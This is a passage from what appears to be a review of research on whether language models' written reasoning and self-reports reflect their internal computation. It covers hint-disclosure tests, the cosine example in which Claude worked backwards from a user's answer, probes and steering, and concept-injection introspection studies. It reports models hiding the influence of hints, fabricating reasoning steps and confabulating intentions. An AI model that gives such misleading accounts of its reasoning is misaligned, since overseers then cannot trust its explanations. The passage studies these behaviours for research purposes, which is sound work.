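Researchers have also changed the hidden states directly. In general-purpose image models, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied pictures that conflict with what a model expects, such as an object in an unusual colour. The hidden states contained the visible fact even when the model gave the expected answer instead. Replacing the states at one layer switched 60% to 84% of outputs from the visible answer to the expected one. If medical models behave similarly, a model that reports no sign of a tumour may have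 encoded the tumour in its hidden states without using that information in its answer, and its explanation would misdescribe those states.

Interventions on medical models have been less precise. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes attempts to strengthen or weaken single concepts inside MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. The attempts had little success, and some made the model invent or omit unrelated findings. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026), similar changes to three radiology models improved their reports by a moderate but statistically significant amount. Testing a stated reason, however, requires changing one finding without affecting the others, not just improving the report overall.

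## Does a language model's written reasoning match the computation behind its answer?

The medical models in the previous section often followed their written reasoning even after researchers had changed a clinical detail in it. A chain of thought can influence the answer because it comes first, so a model can write down an intermediate result and use it later.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of converting the hexadecimal number 66666 to decimal. A model may be unable to do this reliably in one forward pass, but it can write out the steps and the result, 419,430, and then refer back to that number. Shorter calculations don't need any writing. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin in a single forward pass, without writing "Texas". A chain of thought can therefore help cause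 an answer while leaving out most of the computation or describing it wrongly.

### Damaging the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied substantially between tasks, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

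Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran two similar tests on five small models and four tasks. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with faulty reasoning that implied the opposite answer often had a larger effect. In the task of spotting anachronisms, the faulty reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers, although written reasoning improved accuracy little on average in that task. As with the medical models, the fact that a model follows edited reasoning doesn't show that it needed its own reasoning to reach its original answer.

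### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know a model's real reasons, so they often add one themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. As Young describes it, they biased prompts toward particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure, and the models followed the bias without mentioning it. Young's own experiment has four steps:

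1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have another language model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of switches for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. The six kinds of hint came from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models. Young reports their rates as well as new ones:

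| Model | Chen, Benton and colleagues | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 39.7% |

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 are very far apart. Young's hints were more explicit, but the choice of judge may explain more of the gap. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a July 2026 rerun on 30 models, used the original hint wordings. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 again appeared to disclose the hints much more often than in the 2025 results. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the rate was close to the original figure. Nobody has established which judge is right, so a single disclosure rate isn't a reliable measure of a model.

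Comparisons made with one judge are more informative. All 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Leaving out questions a model could sometimes answer correctly without help reduced the gap to 19 points. Cornish and Rogers (2025) report an even larger difference on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correct hint may be easier to leave out because a model can often find a sound argument for the same answer.

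The rerun also checked a claim in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, that recent Claude models follow such hints too rarely for the test to work. Every Claude model, including Claude Fable 5, followed some hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, as Anthropic does for its newest models, so a summary may have left out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

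People who read only a model's final answer miss the influence of hints much more often than people who also read its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither.

### Contradictions without hints

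Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for bad reasoning in models' answers to ordinary questions. The study gave 15 leading models, and one without chat training, 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?" If a model answers yes to both, at least one answer must be wrong.

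Gemini 1.5 Pro did this when comparing the lengths of two novels, *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*. It consistently put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it usually put that book at more than 800 pages, but when asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600. Each piece of reasoning looks fine on its own, and both lead to the answer yes.

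To avoid counting random mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if three things were true:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned toward yes or toward no.
- Its mistakes went in the direction of that lean.

They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. They estimate that about 2% of the questions remain ambiguous, so I wouldn't read much into differences among the lowest rates.

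In a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the model kept its facts the same but changed its argument, which suggests that a question's wording does not only affect which facts a model recalls. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B also detected some of the model's lean before the reasoning began, and it explained about 67% of the variation in how often the model answered yes to different types of question. This suggests that the lean comes before the arguments, but the researchers did not test whether changing the lean inside the model would change the arguments.

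### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced and intervened on a case of this kind. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The attribution graph showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, so that multiplying by 5 later would give 4. The 0.8 still looks like a reasonable estimate because the true value is about 0.755.

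Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" in the real model moved its response away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the answer that the user suggested, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. When they did the same with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the right answer.

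This is strong evidence that the written calculation was false. But the text still helped cause the final answer, because the model multiplied the 0.8 it had written by 5. The text was misleading about where the 0.8 came from. In the Gemini example, the model may similarly have chosen page counts to fit an answer and then compared the numbers it had written.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the problem was artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. Their graph also leaves out how the model came to attend to the user's answer.

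### Reading the answer before the text reaches it

If a model has settled on an answer before it writes its reasoning, a probe may be able to detect that answer before the reasoning begins. Cox and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning. For each task, they separately averaged the states that preceded a final "yes" and a final "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a direction, w.

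On the scale Tomlin and colleagues used for Go, where guessing scores 0.5, the probes scored at least 0.988 for anachronisms and 0.993 for judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests the models often worked out those answers while writing.

The researchers then added a multiple of w to the hidden state at every token the model wrote:

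new state = old state + αw

Pushing the model along w often reversed its answer, more often than pushing it along random directions of the same size. In one case, the push toward "yes" led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, a false premise that supported its new answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. However, the push continued throughout the reasoning, so it may have biased each step instead of changing a decision the model had already made. In a test on a reasoning model, neither w nor random directions changed many answers.

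#### Large reasoning models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the hidden states of all the tokens so far, with learned weights for which tokens mattered.
- The researchers stopped the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
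- Another language model read the text so far and reported which answer it had indicated, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe assigned more than 90% probability to the same option throughout. The probe's probability for one option stayed above 90% throughout 215 of 522 MMLU responses.

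On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the average differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

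The paper calls reasoning "performative" when the model continues to write as though undecided after becoming confident. That seems a fair description of the "New World Order" response, but later reasoning can still change an early answer. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. The model then wrote about how Python 3 differs, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

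Still, most of the later text on MMLU made little difference to accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of the model's original performance.

#### What is the probe reading?

A probe that predicts a model's final answer may only be detecting a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several named candidates. They probed Qwen3.5-4B's internal states at the token just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. In 96.6% of cases, one probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention. Another probe, trained to identify the final answer from the same states, was correct 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

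They then used the kind of probe from *Reasoning Theater* on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with MMLU questions, and found the opposite, that the final answer was easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Even before the reasoning mentioned any option by letter, the probe was about 40 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. The probe was not just computing the correct answer, because on questions the model got wrong, it gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%.

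The objection is serious for probes placed just before a model names a candidate, but it doesn't account for the early answers on MMLU. Those results still don't establish exactly when a model settles on an answer, since a hidden state can favour one answer while the model could still change it.

### Is leaving out a hint the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A chain of thought could omit a hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, while correctly reporting other considerations that affected the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that mentioning a hint isn't an intermediate step like converting a number, so training a model to get right answers does little to make it mention the hint.

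Zaman and Srivastava support their argument by sampling many responses to each hinted question. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, faithful@k rose to nearly 90% for one small model at k = 16. They take the increase as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful.

I don't think the increase supports this. If each response independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it. Faithful@k rises with k for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. Someone who read a single response would still find no mention of it nine times out of ten. In the small models, faithful@k barely rose for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

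Their second argument relies on causal mediation, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the reasoning. Let x be the original question, c the reasoning the model writes for it, and c_h the reasoning it writes when the question includes a hint. The indirect effect is the average of

p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

where p is the probability of the hinted answer. The question contains no hint in either term, so any difference comes from the reasoning. With the professor's suggestion, the effect was above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

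This is good evidence that the reasoning wasn't just added after the model had made its decision. But the cosine calculation would pass the same test. If researchers gave the model the original problem without the user's answer, and the line stating that the cosine is 0.8, it would probably still multiply by 5 and get 4. So the text can carry a hint's effect through to the answer and still be wrong about where a number came from.

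Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning is false, and they say they don't regard all chains of thought as faithful. But for someone checking whether a model was biased, an incomplete account can be as unhelpful as a false one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends checking written reasoning against interventions on the model's internals before relying on it as an explanation.

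### Tasks that need the text

Another defence of written reasoning is that it should be more informative when a model can't do the task without it. Much of the evidence on timing fits this. Answers became readable gradually on GPQA Diamond, and before the reasoning began, probes did worst on logical deduction. *Why2Speak* (2026) provides a particularly clear case in a model that can decline to act. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes predicted the decision no better than a text-only baseline. At the end, they scored 0.976, although by then they may have been detecting a conclusion the model had already written.

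But a hard problem doesn't by itself make the written reasoning reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer when the cosine was too hard for it to compute. In the July 2026 rerun, nearly all the models followed wrong hints more often on GPQA Diamond than on the easier MMLU.

Hard mathematics problems can have the same effect without a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. The model found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. Its answer, n = 1, was correct, but the reasoning contained no such examination. When shown this step in a new conversation, the same model judged it invalid.

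Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when a problem has too many steps for a single forward pass but the model can carry out each one, as in the hexadecimal conversion. On easier problems, the model may have its answer before it starts writing, and on harder ones, it may write steps that lead to an answer it got elsewhere.

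## Can a language model report on its own internal states?

When asked how it had computed a sum, Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the 1, but the trace of its internals contradicted that explanation. Other reports could still be accurate. Since 2024, researchers have looked for cases in which a model's report about itself depends on its hidden states, and some have trained models to give more accurate reports.

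### What would count as introspection?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions. The first two, accuracy and grounding, together amount to grounded text. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may only be repeating a phrase from its training. Lindsey also requires:

- **Internality:** The state's influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that keeps writing about the sea could work out from its own sentences that something is pushing it toward the subject.
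- **Metacognitive representation:** The model registers something about the state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and fill the gap with the likeliest word, without having registered anything.

Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for the last condition.

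*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. Researchers can use this test for privileged information without looking inside either model, whereas testing for grounding usually means changing a hidden state.

### Injecting a concept

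Researchers rarely know exactly what a hidden state contains, so Lindsey adds a known concept to it. To get a vector for "bread", he records the model's hidden state just before it responds to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average state for other words. He then tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. He adds a multiple of the vector at one layer, as Cox and colleagues did with their "yes" direction, while the model reads this question and writes its answer.

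Naming the injected concept is weak evidence of introspection, because adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it introspects. The model's yes-or-no answer about whether it detects an injected thought is more informative. A trial therefore counts as a success only if the model coherently reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the right one. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then changed its answer.

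Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. This didn't produce more yes answers, so the injections weren't simply making the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey also considered whether the model was saying yes so that it could talk about the injected concept. When the prompt let it discuss any concept after answering no, the detection rate was still 18%.

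Much of what the model adds may be invented. Opus 4.1 described one injection as "overly intense", and the experiment can't check that.

Another experiment separates a grounded claim from a confabulated one. Lindsey shows Opus 4.1 a sentence, asks what word comes to mind, and inserts an unrelated word such as "bread" as the model's reply. When asked whether it meant to say this, the model normally calls it an accident. But if he injects "bread" into the hidden states before the inserted reply, the model more often claims that it meant to say the word, and makes up a reason. Injecting it after the reply doesn't have this effect. The claim of intention therefore depends on the earlier states, while the reason is much like those given by people who defended a choice of photograph they had never made.

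### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one. However, Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

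Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things regardless of which concept was injected. If they had partial access to the concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute correct guesses to the injection pushing the model toward the word.

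Qwen also sometimes said yes to control questions that should always get a no. At one setting, it said in 29% of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for injected thoughts at the layers the study focused on, so Qwen does seem to detect some injections. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small models, a general shift toward "yes" accounted for the whole effect.

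*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. Some features promote the answer "No" by default. Injections activate various earlier features that suppress these default features, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account.

The same work rules out the simple explanation that some concept vectors happen to point in a "say yes" direction. If so, pushing a state one way along a line might produce a yes, but pushing it the opposite way should not. For pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often, both directions triggered detection 23.3% of the time. However, a general detector of unusual states would also produce this result.

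#### A "no" can hide a signal

The training a model receives after learning to predict text strongly affects its answers. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In Gemma after its later training, removing the direction in its hidden states associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. So models may deny detecting anything partly because they have learned to deny having internal states.

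Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and stopped injecting it before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through the stored results of earlier processing. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The intermediate states in some late layers favoured "yes" almost completely, but the last few layers reversed this.

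These results depend heavily on the prompt. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that information about which concept was injected can survive in the model. When they gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts, a late layer assigned 99.9% of the probability to "programming" when that was the injected concept, and 89% to "death" when that was. It never identified "cats" or "bread" when those were injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may only have made the concept more prominent, without the model recognising that it had been injected.

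### An injected thought or just something odd?

In Lindsey's experiment, the claims "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the two claims by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nobody alters its activations.

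Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injection and no injection, but they also often classified the gaslight trials as injections. This test wasn't very fair because neither option describes a manipulated prompt, so Singh and colleagues added a third option that does. Llama then performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention" regardless of the trial type.

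This is good evidence that these two models can't tell an altered activation from an odd prompt. Their reports still depend on their hidden states, though. In an ordinary injection trial, the prompt is identical with and without the injection, so the extra yes answers must come from the internal change. The models seem to have grounds for reporting that something is unusual, but not for the more specific claim that someone has injected a thought. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Opus 4.1, which might do better.

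Singh and colleagues also think introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states *as* states, and that accurate reports alone can't establish this. For example, a program could output "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state became too large. The report would be accurate and the state would cause it, but few people would call this introspection. Lindsey makes a weaker, functional claim and accepts that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised.

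#### Finding the altered sentence

Identifying where an injection happened looks harder. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) test this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They give OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, alter the hidden states for one of them, and ask the model which one it was. They also train a linear probe to identify that sentence from the hidden state at the point where the model answers.

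| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model eventually learns to report the location of an injection, but a probe could easily read the location long before that. Even before training, when the network was in its random starting state, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. An injection evidently leaves a trace that passes through the layers even when the network hasn't learned to monitor anything.

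Rubin and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the same trace as the probe. Finding an altered sentence may be much easier for a model than working out why it chose an answer. The result is also fragile, since moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 lowered the released model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Binder and colleagues avoid artificial injections by asking models to predict their own behaviour. In a typical question, they ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model must answer without writing any reasoning.

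Models were initially bad at predicting their own behaviour, so the researchers trained them on about 30,000 examples of it. They also trained other models to predict the same behaviour, then tested all the models on new sets of questions. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

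A model could predict the second character of its response by starting to compute the response and extracting that character, much as Claude got from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Binder and colleagues suggest this explanation, which they call self-simulation. It would count as privileged access, but only to what the model would write, not why. It would also explain why models couldn't predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

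In the most practically useful test, the trained Llama predicted its own behaviour slightly less accurately than GPT-4o did. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, while GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

#### The problem of similar models

A model may predict its own behavior better than other models do simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, control for this using 21 open models, including versions of OLMo that differ only in their random starting numbers.

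They measure which of two nearly identical sentences a model finds more probable, by calculating

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to each sentence. They then ask the model which sentence is better English. If it can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near twin. They didn't. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but there was no additional advantage when both were the same model. A second experiment, on predicting words, also found no such advantage.

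The models answered the questions accurately, but their answers agreed only weakly with their probabilities. This suggests that they judge a sentence's grammar partly by a different process from the one they use to write.

This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues' results, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models and studied a different kind of knowledge. But Binder and colleagues compared models as different as Llama and GPT-4o. Their results would be stronger evidence of *self*-knowledge if a model also predicted its own behavior better than a nearly identical model did.

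### Training models to explain themselves

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* includes a task in which models describe what kind of text activates a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B receives the feature's vector in place of a token and learns to produce descriptions that match those from existing interpretability tools. On new features, it scored 76.2 out of 100. After the same training, Llama-3-8B, a closely related earlier version, scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

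Two other tasks are closer to explaining a decision. In one, the model predicts what would happen to its output if researchers replaced part of its hidden state. In the other, it predicts how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if researchers removed a planted hint. The figures below are the percentages of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were exactly correct.

| Explainer | Replacing a hidden state | Removing a hint |
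|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but its answer changed in about half the cases. Training corrects much of this error.

Singh and colleagues argue that a model's advantage at explaining its own internals follows from its architecture. A model already computes with its own kind of hidden states, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. The model therefore needn't have any special ability to inspect itself to gain this advantage. The near twin's score supports this, as do the results for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 12.6 when describing complete hidden states, compared with 49.7 for the 8B model. Giving the larger model a head start at translating between the two models'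 states raised its score to 33.8.

Singh and colleagues are probably right about where much of the advantage comes from. But a description of a hidden state can depend on that state and be true of it for purely architectural reasons, so someone who wants a true description needn't care whether the model was introspecting in the psychological sense. The more serious limitation is that researchers can already answer all the training questions by experiment. Self-explanation becomes much more valuable if the training also improves answers to questions they can't check.

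#### Reporting how much each factor counted

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, test reports about the factors behind a choice. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 imaginary agents, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat. Each agent had five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height. It chose the option with the higher value of

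ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

where ω is a weight and o is the option's score on that attribute. The training examples contained the choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, it was only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

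This training also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. That is encouraging, but these weights, unlike the instilled ones, were not random, so a model could get better at reporting them by guessing better what Jean Valjean would prefer.

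Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose high ceilings may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth as someone who likes high ceilings. Their reports would then be accurate without drawing on whatever produces their choices.

Improvements may not extend far beyond the kind of case used in training. Hase and Potts (2026) report a gain of 35 points in a setting with planted hints but only 2 points in a broader one.

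### The comparison with people

Psychologists have long had similar doubts about human self-reports. In an influential 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald see a parallel with their own results, in which a real signal that something is unusual comes with an invented account of what it is.

People are sometimes more reliable than this. Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people's reports of how they weighted different attributes correlated with their actual weights at about 0.80. That is the highest correlation yet observed, and only slightly above that of the trained models. Both figures rely on weights estimated from many choices, so a person or a model could report those weights accurately and still be wrong about what determined any particular choice.

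## How are a language model's activations translated into text?

When a model reports on itself, its answer passes through final layers that may have learned to output denials of internal states. Researchers can avoid this by copying a hidden state out of the model and giving it to a verbalizer, a model that describes the state or answers questions about it. The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target model, since a copy already works with the same kind of activations. Methods differ mainly in how the copy learns to read a hidden state and where the right answers come from.

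### Putting a state into another prompt

The simplest methods involve no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, move a state from one prompt to another:

1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state at one token and layer.
2. Run the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "x".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one.
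4. Let the model continue the second prompt.

The second prompt determines what kind of text the model writes. To get descriptions, the researchers listed a few names, each followed by a short description, and ended the list with the placeholder. They then took states from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open model. With the state from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With the state from layer 4, it described a title held by female sovereigns. It described Diana herself only with the state from layer 6. The model therefore seems to combine "Wales" with the earlier words over its first six layers.

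However, the model keeps computing after it receives the state. If it writes "dollar" in response to a state from "United States", the state may have contained the currency, or later computation may have added it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. The model can't get any more information from the original text, because the second prompt doesn't include it.

They also compared the method with linear probes on 12 kinds of facts, and it was significantly more accurate on six. For currencies, its accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 17.7% for the probes. But the scoring was much more generous to their method. Its answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens for at least one choice of layer in step 3, while each probe gave only one answer. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probes. The results show that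 the method works without training data, but they don't show that it reads states more accurately than a well-trained probe.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a similar method in which the second prompt asks the model to summarise a message, and the hidden state takes the message's place. They noticed that the model often keeps writing after it has used up what the state contains. It might write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when the state contains only Mount Everest. They therefore give each word a relevancy score:

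P(word | prompt, earlier words, state) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

If the state raises the probability of "Everest" from almost 0 to 0.9, that word scores about 0.9. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.6 after "popular tourist" with or without the state, it scores 0. Finding the words that depend on the state this way takes little computation, but a word can depend on a state and still describe it wrongly.

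### Training on questions with known answers

A model that hasn't been trained to interpret hidden states has never received a middle-layer state in place of an ordinary word, so it may misread one. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) address this in *LatentQA* by training the verbalizer on questions about hidden states. To get questions with known answers, they put an instruction in the target model's prompt, such as to talk like a pirate, and record the hidden states during the conversation that follows. Another language model writes questions and answers based on the instruction, and the verbalizer learns to answer the questions from the states. In some examples, it receives only states from the conversation and none from the instruction, so it has to infer the instruction from how the target processed other text.

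These answers are true of the instruction, but nobody checks that the states contain them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that the answers often aren't easy to find in the states, in which case the training may reward guessing.

#### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a verbalizer on a wider range of tasks so that it can answer questions unlike those in its training. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the states came from, one placeholder per state, and a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add the target's state v to the verbalizer's own early-layer state h:

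new state = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector always has the same length as h, the state it is added to. The verbalizer can therefore take vectors of very different lengths as input, including differences between two states.

They used about a million training examples of three kinds:

- Questions about hidden instructions, from Pan and colleagues' data.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
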